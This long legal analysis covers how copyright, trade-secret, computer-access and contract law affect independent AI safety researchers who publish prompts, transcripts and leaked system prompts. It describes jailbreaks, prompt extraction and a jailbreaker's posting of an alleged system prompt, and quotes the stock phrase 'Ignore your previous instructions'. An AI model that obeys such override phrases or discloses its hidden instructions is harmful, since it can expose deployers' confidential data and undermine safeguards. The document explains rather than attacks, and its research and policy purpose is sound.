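# Copyright, trade-secret and contract claims over AI prompts, transcripts and model behaviour, and their effect on independent safety research

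## What safety researchers collect, and which laws may restrict it

Much research on the safety of AI systems consists of sending messages to a large language model (a program, trained on huge amounts of text, that writes replies to its users) and reading the replies. Researchers do this hundreds or thousands of times to learn how often the model gives wrong, biased or dangerous answers. Some work for the companies that make the models, while others work at universities, non-profits and news organisations and get access to the models much as any customer would. They collect a large amount of text, partly their own and partly generated by a company's system, and they usually want to publish it because nobody can check their findings without it.

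A company that objects to the publication may claim copyright in the words, call them a trade secret, argue that the researcher got past a barrier without permission, or rely on the terms of service that the researcher accepted when opening the account. Each of these grounds has its own rules and exceptions, and a claim that succeeds against some of the researcher's material may fail against the rest.

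### Five kinds of material

Researchers start with their own test prompts (a prompt is the text a user sends to a model). Many are ordinary questions that a patient or student might ask. Others are jailbreak prompts, written to get a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Jailbreak prompts are a staple of red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or cause harm to find its weaknesses.

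Companies also write prompts. A developer, or a deployer (a business that builds a product on a model), puts a system prompt before every conversation to instruct the model, and usually hides it from users. The prompt can set a tone, rule out subjects and describe the tools the model may use. Some are as long as a book. In November 2026 Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5.2 and published a system prompt of 31,881 characters. According to *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a jailbreaker known as Pliny posted a 953,659-character file the same day and presented it as the full prompt, including tool definitions. About 330,000 of those characters described 128 tools. One line stated that Anthropic had deliberately weakened the model's ability to optimise the low-level code that runs on AI chips, and that the model should doubt its own judgement on such work.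 An outside evaluator would want to know this before assessing the model's programming ability.

Researchers can sometimes get a model to reveal its hidden system prompt through ordinary conversation, a technique called prompt extraction. One well-phrased message can be enough, according to *Prompt leaking* (2026), an explainer from the Brazilian news site Jornal 24 Horas. Confirming that the extracted prompt is authentic is harder, because language models can invent plausible text and only the company has the original to compare it with.

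An output is what the model produces in reply to a prompt. A transcript records the user's prompts and the model's outputs in a conversation. If the model has repeated its instructions, a researcher's transcript can also contain sentences that a company employee wrote.

The last category is behaviour descriptions, such as error rates, in which researchers use their own words or numbers to say what a model does. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic". That figure contains none of the chatbots' words. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026), the physician Céline Gounder recounts putting 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other health topics to the US government's chatbot and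 publishing what it got right and wrong. Anyone who quotes an answer to illustrate such findings is also using outputs, so the legal questions about outputs apply too.

### Why outsiders test, and why companies want secrecy

Some developers release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough hardware can test a private copy. Many of the leading commercial models run only on servers that the developer or its partners control. Researchers need an account to reach these models, and the company can restrict it. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's HAI institute, contrasts this dependence with research on public web content. The company can also change the model without telling anyone. Outsiders then can't repeat earlier tests, and the old transcripts may be the best public evidence of how the earlier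 version behaved.

Developers run their own safety tests, but as of early 2025, Stanford HAI objected that outsiders could not confirm the results because companies did not release evaluations that others could reproduce. Outside testers have found faults across a wide range of subjects. In a 2024 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, eight researchers listed weaknesses in languages with little training data and many ways around safety measures. The post accompanied an open letter asking companies to protect good-faith research, meaning testing that aims to find and report flaws and is designed to avoid harm. Only a fairly small group, chosen by the companies, had legal permission to do this work on models already in public use.

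Companies have serious reasons for secrecy, most obviously commercial rivalry. A business may spend months refining a system prompt that a competitor could copy in a minute. Competitors can also train their own models on another model's outputs, which is called distillation. A law-firm article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, warns that people can use distillation and prompt injection (messages written to override a model's instructions) to extract trade secrets. This concern is reasonable for a long system prompt or for outputs in bulk. It is much weaker for an error rate, from which customers can learn a good deal about a product but rivals can learn very little about how to build one.

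Security is another reason. OWASP, a foundation that works on software security, listed system prompt leaks among its ten main risks for generative AI applications in 2025, Jornal 24 Horas reports. A leak can expose passwords or customer data if the deployer has put them in the prompt. Storing a password there is the deployer's mistake, but its customers are still worse off if a stranger publishes the prompt before the deployer fixes it.

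Jailbreak prompts can also be misused. One that works for a researcher will often work for a criminal, and a company reading its logs may be unable to tell which of them sent it. The researchers writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute accepted that companies meant their restrictions to deter malicious users, but objected that they also covered people looking for faults in order to report them.

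### The four bodies of law

US law supplies most of the cases, so the basic definitions here are American. Other countries have comparable laws, which sometimes give different answers.

Copyright protects original works of authorship, such as novels, photographs and software, from the moment the author fixes them in a tangible form. Protection is automatic, but the owner of a US work must register it before suing, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright in General*. Under section 106 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17*, only the owner may reproduce the work, adapt it, distribute copies, or perform or display it publicly, subject to exceptions. A close imitation can infringe even if it is not an exact copy. Anyone may use the facts, ideas, systems and methods of operation in a work, because copyright covers only how the author expresses them. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction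 *Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression* gives the names and addresses in a telephone directory as an example of facts that nobody can copyright.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The definition in Title 18, section 1839 of the U.S. Code covers nearly any business or technical information, including methods and code, but excludes whatever a competitor could readily find out by proper means. The law forbids acquiring a secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery, misrepresentation or inducing someone to breach a duty of secrecy. It also forbids disclosing or using a secret without consent when the person knows, or has reason to know, that it came through improper means or under a duty of secrecy. The statute expressly permits independent discovery and reverse engineering,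 which means finding out how a lawfully obtained product works by examining or testing it. A company that wins can recover its losses, and a court may add up to twice that sum if the conduct was wilful and malicious.

Anti-circumvention and computer-access laws concern how people gain access to works and systems. In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* (2026) gives the example of bypassing the password protection on a music streaming service. Bypassing a lock that only prevents copying is lawful under section 1201, though the copying that follows may infringe copyright. The section also forbids supplying tools for circumvention. It contains permanent exemptions, including narrow ones for security testing and reverse engineering,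 and the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary ones every three years. The temporary exemptions cannot cover the supply of tools, which limits researchers who want to share software as well as results.

Computer-access law protects computers whether or not their contents are under copyright. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. It covers any computer connected to the internet, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Supreme Court read the statute narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), taking an approach that the digital-rights group EFF summarises as "gates-up-or-down". Breaking through a closed gate is a crime, but entering through an open one for a forbidden purpose is not. The Court did not decide whether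 the gate must be a technical barrier, as the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* pointed out at the time.

Contract law usually binds outside researchers through a company's terms of service, which are easy to accept. In *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a dispute over a telephone database on CD-ROM, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit held that a buyer accepted the licence by using the software after having a chance to read it. The program displayed the licence on screen and would not continue until the user agreed, much as many sign-up pages do now. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025. All five prohibited some form of platform abuse, which often included breaching a model's guardrails, the safeguards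 against harmful output. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the terms would prohibit research into breaching guardrails, including red-teaming. They also found it hard to tell which of Google's policies applied to its Gemini models, and noted that users tend not to read such terms. A company can respond to a breach by closing the account, and it may be able to sue.

### Copying, access and promises

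These laws protect different things, so a researcher can comply with one and break another. Copyright restricts copying. Anti-circumvention and computer-access laws restrict access, so someone can break them without copying anything. Contract law enforces promises between parties. In the ProCD case, the Seventh Circuit called a copyright "a right against the world" and said that contracts "generally affect only their parties".

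In that case, ProCD had compiled its database from more than 3,000 telephone directories and sold a consumer edition for about $150, under a licence that allowed only non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought it and resold the listings online through his company. The court assumed that copyright did not protect the listings, but Zeidenberg still lost because he had accepted the licence. The licence would not have bound a stranger who found the disc in the street, but copyright would still have limited what the stranger could do with ProCD's search program.

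EFF gives the example of a researcher who studies bias by collecting housing advertisements from a site whose terms forbid it. Any user can see the advertisements, so collecting them is not a hacking crime, but the researcher may still have broken a contract. Jailbreak prompts raise a similar problem. The US Copyright Office has indicated that using them does not by itself violate section 1201, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, but the terms of service still apply.

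Trade-secret law binds more people than a contract, which binds only those who agreed to it, but it is not a right enforceable against everyone. A researcher who never dealt with the company can be liable for publishing a secret if they had reason to know that someone obtained it improperly, but not if they worked out the same information independently. Liability therefore depends as much on how the researcher got the information as on what it is.

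### The medical chatbot

All these claims can be compared using one hypothetical case. A university researcher wants to know how often a commercial medical chatbot gives wrong answers. The researcher opens an ordinary account, accepts the terms of service and sends 3,000 test questions through the normal chat window. The chatbot's output also includes what seems to be its system prompt. The researcher has never worked for the company and has signed no separate confidentiality agreement with it.

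The researcher then publishes the full transcripts, a table of error rates and the text of the apparent system prompt. The company wants all three removed from the internet.

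## Copyright in prompts

The chatbot company's best copyright claim is over the system prompt, because its staff probably wrote it. The company has no claim to the 3,000 test questions, which the researcher wrote. To win, the company would have to show that copyright protects the system prompt and that the researcher copied protected parts of it. It would also have to overcome a fair use defence, the American exception that allows some copying for purposes such as criticism, news reporting and research.

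Whether a prompt is protected by copyright is separate from whether writing it makes the user the author of the model's reply. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) mostly addresses authorship of the reply, but it states in passing that "prompts themselves, if sufficiently creative, may be copyrightable". The report is advisory, and courts need not follow it. Adobe had argued to the Office that prompts are not copyrightable because a prompt is merely an idea.

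The Office later explains that someone who describes a picture to an image generator is not the picture's author, because prompts are instructions that convey "unprotectible ideas". That wording sounds like agreement with Adobe, but the report doesn't go as far as saying that prompts have no protection. The defendants in a Shanghai lawsuit nevertheless cited the Office for that view, according to a commentary on the case by Sookman (2026).

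### Originality, methods and merger

A work must be original to be protected by copyright, but the standard is low. In *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), a dispute over a telephone directory, the US Supreme Court required only independent creation and minimal creativity. Effort doesn't count towards originality, so a prompt is no more original because a company spent six months testing versions of it.

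Copyright does not protect ideas or methods. This rule, now in section 102(b) of the US copyright statute, goes back to *Baker v. Selden* (1879), in which the Supreme Court held that copyright in a book about bookkeeping gave its owner no control over the bookkeeping system. Similarly, copyright does not stop competitors from using a method set out in a prompt, such as a way to get a chatbot to ask about symptoms before it answers.

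A defendant could go further and argue that a prompt is only a method of operating a machine. Sookman points to *Lotus v. Borland* (1995), in which a US appeals court refused to protect the menu commands of a spreadsheet program because users operated the program through them. But computer programs also operate machines, and US law protects them as literary works, as Behr, Nimonaj and colleagues (2025) note in *Copyrightability of AI Prompts*, a report for the International Trademark Association. A long system prompt seems closer to a program than to a menu. Lotus users had written their own shortcuts with the exact command names, so a competitor needed the same names to run those shortcuts, whereas a chatbot will usually follow an instruction phrased in many different ways.

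Under the merger doctrine, if people can express an idea in only one or a few ways, copyright doesn't protect the words, because that would amount to protecting the idea. American courts disagree about when to apply the doctrine. Behr and colleagues report that some courts use it to decide whether there is any copyright at all, but the Ninth Circuit treats it as a defence to infringement.

### Testing three prompts

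Copyright does not protect the question "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult?", because it is short and commonplace and there are few other ways to ask it. The researcher's whole set of 3,000 questions is more likely to be protected, because US law can protect an original selection and arrangement of unprotected items. Another laboratory could reuse any one question, but might infringe by republishing the entire set.

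Jailbreak prompts vary more in originality. "Ignore your previous instructions" is a stock phrase, but a 150-word role-play with invented characters could well be original, since brevity alone doesn't rule out protection. Behr and colleagues accept that a prompt with the creativity of a haiku or limerick might qualify, although they compare the question to debating how many angels can dance on the head of a pin. The author of a protected prompt would own only its wording, so other researchers could write their own role-plays using the same technique. Some jailbreaks are near-gibberish strings found by automated search. These have no obvious human author, and German law would probably exclude them anyway because a linguistic work must convey meaning.

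A system prompt of several thousand words is much easier to protect. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, posted part of the instructions for ChatGPT's study mode, which include: "Be warm, patient, and plain-spoken; don't use too many exclamation marks or emoji." Any company may tell its chatbot to be friendly and limit its exclamation marks, and it can easily word those instructions differently. Merger therefore does not prevent copyright from protecting a long passage in this style.

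Behr and colleagues conclude that American lawyers generally regard prompts as uncopyrightable, largely because prompts are functional and short. The argument about shortness does not hold for a text this long.

Copyright would still protect only parts of many system prompts. Many, like the file that Pliny posted, contain long descriptions of tools, with names, data types and formats that the software largely determines. A company may also have used a model to draft some passages, and it is unclear whether those have a human author. The company could probably stop someone copying its explanatory prose wholesale, but it couldn't use copyright to stop anyone reporting the prompt's rules.

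### Rulings in China and tests in Europe

At least two Chinese courts have considered whether prompts are copyrightable works, and both refused protection. The first, in Zhangjiagang, ruled on 19 March 2025 that neither the plaintiff's AI-generated pictures nor the prompts used to make them were copyrightable, according to China Law Insight.

The Huangpu District People's Court in Shanghai gave fuller reasons on 6 November 2025. The plaintiff had entered six sets of English prompts into the image generator Midjourney, asking for jellyfish, butterflies and other subjects in the style of the Art Nouveau painter Alphonse Mucha. It found nearly identical pictures in the defendants' publications and demanded 9,000 yuan (about $1,300). The plaintiff compared its prompts to film scripts, which also guide other people's creative work.

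The court rejected the comparison, finding that the prompts listed conventional artistic terms with no grammatical or logical connection and conveyed only an idea of the painting the user wanted. It also worried that protecting short keyword lists would restrict the free use of language. According to China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court*, the plaintiff would have lost anyway because it failed to prove that the defendants controlled the Midjourney account that had used its prompts.

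None of this would rule out copyright in a long system prompt written in full sentences. The Huangpu court accepted that a prompt with distinctive language could be a protected work, and gave the example of a line of poetry comparing snow to pear blossom. It added that more detailed prompts are more likely to qualify, though length is not the test. Sookman doubts that courts elsewhere would reason the same way even about keyword lists. He points out that US law doesn't require "personalized expression" and that the Huangpu court never considered whether the six sets together might be an original compilation.

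The ruling has gained some standing in China. City News Service's *Shanghai Court Issues Landmark AI Prompt Copyright Ruling* reports that the Shanghai High People's Court has since included it in a list of typical intellectual property cases. The High Court said that no earlier judgment had addressed prompts as works, which is hard to reconcile with the Zhangjiagang decision.

EU law protects a text only if it reflects its author's free and creative choices, so purely functional instructions are not protected. The EU's Court of Justice applied this test to leaked documents in *Funke Medien* (2019), after a German newspaper published confidential military reports on Afghanistan. It held that purely informative reports are not protected if the information essentially determines how they are written. A system prompt made up of terse rules might be unprotected for the same reason. UK law is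 more favourable to a company claiming copyright in its prompt. Behr and colleagues describe the UK test as skill, labour or judgment, which even a functional prompt may meet.

### Publishing a leaked system prompt

If copyright protects at least part of the medical chatbot's prompt, an American court would consider fair use, weighing four factors together: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. The precedents concern books, songs and software, so applying them to system prompts is partly guesswork.

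The researcher's purpose is a strong point in their favour, because explaining why a medical product gives wrong answers is different from running a chatbot. If the prompt tells the chatbot not to suggest seeing a doctor, quoting that line beside the error rate is ordinary criticism. Posting the whole file without comment is harder to defend, because the researcher has added nothing to it.

The nature of the work weighs partly for fair use and partly against it. Courts allow more copying from functional texts than from fiction, and in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) the Supreme Court relied partly on this when it excused the copying of about 11,500 lines of code. But a hidden system prompt is probably unpublished, which favours the company. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Court ruled against a magazine that had printed about 300 words from former President Gerald Ford's forthcoming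 memoir. Congress later amended the statute to clarify that unpublished status alone does not rule out fair use.

The amount copied matters most when the researcher publishes the whole prompt. A few sentences quoted from a prompt of several thousand words are a small share, although the *Nation* case shows that even a small share can be too much if it is the heart of the work. But readers can check some findings only against the full text, such as a finding that the prompt contains no instruction about medical emergencies.

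On market effect, the company sells access to a chatbot, not copies of its prompt. However, *Copyrightability of Artificial Intelligence Prompts* (Wu, 2025) describes a growing trade in prompts, so a company could claim that it has lost possible licence fees. Copying by competitors is also a real harm, but short extracts don't cause it. The Supreme Court held in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994) that copyright doesn't protect against damage from effective criticism, so if patients leave because the prompt is alarming, the company can't count that loss.

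Extracts with commentary are therefore likely to be fair use. Publishing the full prompt is riskier, but a non-commercial researcher who needs the whole text to support a finding has a reasonable argument for fair use. A paraphrase that reports the rules in new words doesn't need to rely on fair use, because it takes only ideas. But a paraphrase that stays too close to the original wording can still infringe. In *Salinger v. Random House* (1987), a federal appeals court blocked a biography that closely paraphrased J.D. Salinger's unpublished letters.

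EU copyright law has specific exceptions instead of a general fair use defence. Its quotation exception applies only to works already lawfully made available to the public, so it would not cover extracts from a leaked prompt. A journalist might still rely on the exception for reporting current events.

### Removal before any ruling

The company can often get the prompt removed without going to court. Under section 512 of the DMCA, a website that hosts users' material can avoid liability for their infringements if it meets certain conditions, including removing material quickly after a valid notice. The notice must identify the copyrighted work and the allegedly infringing material, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The sender doesn't have to register the copyright first. The writer Cory Doctorow complains in Pluralistic (2026) that the system allows removal "without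 any kind of evidence, let alone a judicial order".

Senders of takedown notices face some risk. The form on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, requires a declaration under penalty of perjury. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* also warns that anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation about infringement may have to pay damages. In *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015), the Ninth Circuit required senders to consider fair use before sending a notice, but a sender who makes an honest mistake about fair use is not liable, because the misrepresentation was not a knowing one.

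A GitHub repository is a project folder that can hold text and data as well as code. Under GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*, a user has about one business day to edit the repository if a takedown notice covers only part of it, but GitHub disables the whole repository if the notice claims all of it. A researcher who keeps the system prompt, transcripts and error rates in one repository could therefore lose access to all three on GitHub, even though the company has no copyright in the error rates.

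The researcher can respond with a counter-notice stating, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake or that the company misidentified the material. The researcher must also give their name and address and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The host forwards the counter-notice to the company and restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the company sues first. A researcher with a good fair use argument may still decide not to send one, because it gives a well-funded opponent the contact details and consent to jurisdiction it needs to sue.

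### The Claude Code notices

Anthropic has used this procedure several times over Claude Code, its programming tool. On 10 March 2025 it complained about a repository that it said contained its original work. It listed many of the repository's forks (copies made by other users) and stated that, judging by a representative number of them, all or most infringed too. GitHub disabled the whole network of 438 repositories, according to the notice in its public archive (Anthropic, 2025). A second notice (Anthropic, 2025) concerned OpenAGI, a coding assistant that a developer had built from code extracted from Claude Code, with the login requirement removed. GitHub disabled 15 repositories in response.

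A much larger removal followed after Anthropic accidentally released the source code for Claude Code in a public update on 31 March 2026. The file contained 512,000 lines, according to *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026). *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (Axios, 2026) reported that the code gave a clear picture of Anthropic's plans for longer autonomous tasks and for agents that work together. Programmers also found techniques for getting Claude models to work as a coding agent, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code*.

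GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories after Anthropic sent a takedown request. PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* reported that Anthropic then withdrew the request for all but one repository and 96 forks. The developer Theo Browne lost a fork that contained no leaked code, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). He had only edited a "skill", a set of instructions for Claude Code.

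To prevent this kind of overreach, GitHub promised in *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) not to disable forks automatically unless a notice explicitly included them. But by 2025, it would disable a whole network of more than 100 repositories if the sender alleged that all or most forks infringed to the same extent. A sender could therefore use one sentence in a notice to remove work they had never looked at.

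The Wall Street Journal reported that one programmer responded to the 2026 notice by rewriting the tool's functions in other programming languages. Copying what a program does is lawful, but a line-by-line translation of its code can still infringe, much like an unauthorised translation of a novel.

These notices concerned software, and they don't establish that copyright protects a system prompt on its own. GitHub cautions that posting a notice in its archive implies no judgment on the claim. Still, the maintainer of the *leaked-system-prompts* collection asks contributors to leave out sensitive commercial source code so that a DMCA notice doesn't take down the whole repository. According to the repository's description, many research papers cite the collection.

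### Openly licensed instructions

Some developers have waived copyright in important documents about their models. OpenAI released its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, under a CC0 dedication in February 2025. Anthropic did the same in January 2026 with Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. CC0 is a standard legal text that waives the owner's copyright as far as the law allows, so researchers can reproduce these documents in full, translate them or turn them into test questions without relying on fair use.

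Anthropic has posted a system prompt for Claude Fable 5.2, so anyone can read it, and quoting it is easier to defend because the text is now published. Posting the prompt does not by itself license anyone to republish all of it.

A behaviour document also can't replace a system prompt as evidence. It describes how the developer wants a model to behave in general, whereas the system prompt contains the instructions for a particular product. If the medical chatbot's developer publishes a document promising candid health advice and the deployer's hidden prompt tells the model to play down risks, a researcher needs the text of both to show the conflict.

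## Copyright in outputs and transcripts

Most of the words in the researcher's transcripts are the chatbot's replies. The company's copyright claim to those replies is much weaker than its claim to the system prompt, because American law treats them as having no human author and does not grant copyright in text without one.

### The human-authorship rule

The leading case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, began when Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register an image called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He named a program he had built, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author and listed himself only as the owner. The Copyright Office refused because no human had made the image. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in March 2025, and Judge Millett (2025) held that only a work with a human author can qualify for copyright.

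The Copyright Act does not define "author", so Millett looked at its other provisions about authors. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some of the author's rights pass to a widow, widower or children, and an owner needs a signature to transfer a copyright. Machines have no lifespans, heirs or signatures, and the Act consistently treats them as tools. Millett did not make any one of these traits a condition of authorship. For example, married women in the nineteenth century wrote protected books even though the law did not let them own the copyrights.

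Thaler also argued that he owned the picture the way an employer owns what its staff produce. AI companies might like this argument, because companies own most of their copyrights that way. The trial court rejected it because an employer can only take over a copyright that exists, and the picture never had one.

The case left open whether someone can be the author of an AI's output because he made and used the AI. Thaler argued this late in the proceedings, but the appeals court refused to consider it because he had not raised it with the Copyright Office. Elsewhere, in a passage quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the court described the possible human author as whoever "created, operated, or used" the AI. A developer could point to the word "created", but the claim would be weak for most chatbot replies. The developer's staff never saw the researcher's question and did not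 choose the words of the answer. They may have trained the model to sound calm and friendly, but copyright does not protect a general style.

On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). The denial leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it, so other appeals courts could still disagree.

### Whether prompting makes someone an author

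Thaler told the U.S. Copyright Office that the machine had worked on its own. People who use chatbots at least write a prompt, so they have a better claim to authorship. But the Office's 2025 report on copyright and AI concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output. If someone asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, for example, the system chooses the rhymes, the structure and the words in each line. The Office limited this conclusion to "current generally available technology" (quoted in Sookman 2025, *Understanding the copyrightability of AI*), so its answer could change if users gain more control.

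Jason Allen is challenging this view in a federal court in Colorado. In 2022 he used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won first place in a Colorado State Fair competition. He told the Office that he had entered prompts at least 624 times, covering features such as the subject, tone, colours and composition. Midjourney produced four images each time. Allen accepted one, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it. According to *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* (Brooks, 2026), he compares this to using a camera and relies on *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), in which the Supreme Court accepted that a photographer can be an author.

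In its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office compared Allen to a collector who gives a painter general directions and looks at several attempts before accepting one. It argued that the number of attempts doesn't matter because copyright does not reward effort. The Office also pointed to an example in which the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve quite different pitchers, so the person writing the prompt had not decided what the pitcher would look like. Allen would not reveal his own prompts, saying that would be like explaining a magic trick, so the Office couldn't compare them with his picture. The Office had offered to register his edits if he gave up his claim to the underlying Midjourney image, but he declined.

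Both sides have asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026), updated on 17 November, describes these motions but no ruling. A second case began in May 2026, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026). The plaintiff has stronger facts in this case, because the image started as a photograph that the applicant, Ankit Sahni, had taken himself.

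Allen's case may not settle much for chatbots, because a chatbot usually takes the earlier conversation into account in each reply. The Office noted that nothing in the record showed Allen's first 623 prompts affecting how Midjourney handled the 624th, and that newer systems that edit an image on request were not at issue. A user who spends an hour telling a chatbot to cut one sentence and reword another has more control over the output than Allen had. A researcher who asks a question and records the answer has much less. If the same question produces fifty differently worded answers, it's hard to argue that the researcher chose the words.

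The company gains no copyright in the replies whichever side wins. Most replies have no owner if the Office is right, while Allen's position would give users ownership of some. An Allen victory could create copyright problems for researchers who publish other people's conversations, because those people might then own some of the replies as well as their own messages.

### What the company can still claim

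Without a copyright in the replies, the company can't use copyright law to stop the researcher publishing them. It would also struggle to register the replies, a step that comes before a lawsuit, because the Copyright Office requires applicants to disclaim AI-generated material unless the amount is trivial. The company could sue after a refusal, but it would have to convince a judge that the Office was wrong.

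A takedown notice avoids that step, but the sender must swear that it is authorised to act for the copyright owner. A company that knows nobody owns copyright in the replies cannot honestly swear this, though the website may still remove the transcripts.

Some words in a reply may still belong to the company. If the chatbot recites its system prompt, the employee's sentences keep whatever copyright protection they had. *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), which the Office's brief in Allen's case discusses, supports this. A man had assembled several maps and told a printing firm in detail how to combine them. The court held that he could be the author because the printer had only carried out his directions. The company might also own a long safety notice that its lawyers wrote and the chatbot displays word for word, though a one-line warning is probably too short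 to protect.

### Terms that give outputs to users

Large developers often promise not to claim outputs. OpenAI's 2025 terms assigned to the user whatever rights OpenAI had in the output, "if any". Anthropic's consumer terms did something similar, provided the user complied with the rest of the terms.

The words "if any" matter because an assignment can only transfer rights that exist. An American user who receives an unprotected reply gets no copyright from the assignment, so they can't use the assignment to stop others from copying the text. It still gives the user a defence if the developer later claims to own the reply. Anthropic's condition weakens that defence for red-teamers, because the company could argue that someone who broke its usage rules never received the assignment.

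The medical chatbot company's terms may differ from those of the developer whose model it uses, and could state that the company owns every answer. Such a clause can't create a copyright that the law withholds, but it might support a claim for breach of contract against the researcher, who agreed to it. Brooks concludes that certainty about who owns AI-assisted work now comes mainly from contracts. That may be true between a client and an advertising agency, but it isn't true of a newspaper that finds the transcripts online and never agreed to the terms.

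### Britain and China

UK law gives the company a better argument, because section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects certain works that a computer generates without a human author. It treats the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author, and the protection lasts for 50 years. But with generative AI, that will usually be the person who enters the prompt, according to RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*. On that reading, the researcher would be the owner.

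A developer could cite *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006) in reply. The High Court held that the author of the images shown on screen during a computer pool game was the programmer, who had designed the graphics and written the rules for combining them, rather than the player. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot user contributes more to the result than a player lining up a shot. The law also requires a work to be original, and it is hard to see how to apply that test to a text with no human author.

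The UK government wants to abolish this protection but has not decided when. It published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* in March 2026. Removal now seems likely, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026), but the government deferred the decision. It would keep protection for works that people make with AI's help.

Until the law changes, an assignment like OpenAI's helps a British researcher more than an American one. If a court decided that the developer was the author of a reply, the terms would pass the copyright to the user. Without the assignment, the researcher would need one of the UK's fair dealing exceptions. The exceptions for quotation and criticism cover only works already available to the public, which a reply in a private chat probably isn't.

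Chinese courts have sometimes protected AI output. In 2019 a court in Shenzhen protected a stock-market report that the technology company Tencent had generated with its own software, because Tencent's staff had made creative choices about the data, template and style. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court gave the copyright in an AI-generated portrait to the user who had written the prompts and adjusted the settings, reasoning that the model's designers had only made a tool. A later court ruling in Zhangjiagang refused protection for AI-generated pictures, so protection depends heavily on what the person did. The Tencent case gives chatbot companies only limited support for claiming copyright in outputs, because Tencent produced the report itself instead of supplying software to a customer who asked for one.

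### One transcript, line by line

Suppose that in one test conversation, the researcher poses as a worried father and describes a child's fever in an invented 150-word letter. The chatbot gives medical advice, then recites two paragraphs word for word from a recent book on children's health. A volunteer then takes over and types a 400-word account of her son's asthma. In its last reply, the chatbot repeats several of her sentences.

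The researcher wrote the letter, so only the researcher can use copyright to object to someone copying it, unless an employment agreement gives the rights to the university. Under American law, nobody can use copyright to object to the publication of the chatbot's advice. Copyright would not protect the doses in any case, because they are facts.

The author or publisher of the children's book can object to the paragraphs the chatbot recited. To prove infringement, a copyright owner must show copying and substantial similarity. The Congressional Research Service says evidence that the AI system was trained on the work might help show copying. Publishing the paragraphs is a separate act from the chatbot's reciting them, so the researcher can't avoid responsibility just because the chatbot produced the text.

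Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book. They estimated how likely the model was to produce each passage, so they could report the result without reprinting the novel. The Regional Court in Munich ruled in 2025 that OpenAI had infringed copyright in German song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. It held OpenAI, not the people who typed the prompts, responsible for those outputs. The ruling helps people who test models for memorised text, but it doesn't give them permission to publish the text they extract.

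An output can also cause copyright problems without repeating a book word for word. Syracuse Law Review's *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim* explains that a New York court refused to dismiss a claim against OpenAI by George R.R. Martin and other authors because a jury could find ChatGPT's outputs substantially similar to their works. Those outputs included a detailed summary of one of Martin's novels and an outline for a sequel. The court didn't decide whether the outputs infringed or whether fair use would excuse them, but its ruling gives researchers reason to be careful with long plot summaries as well as exact quotations.

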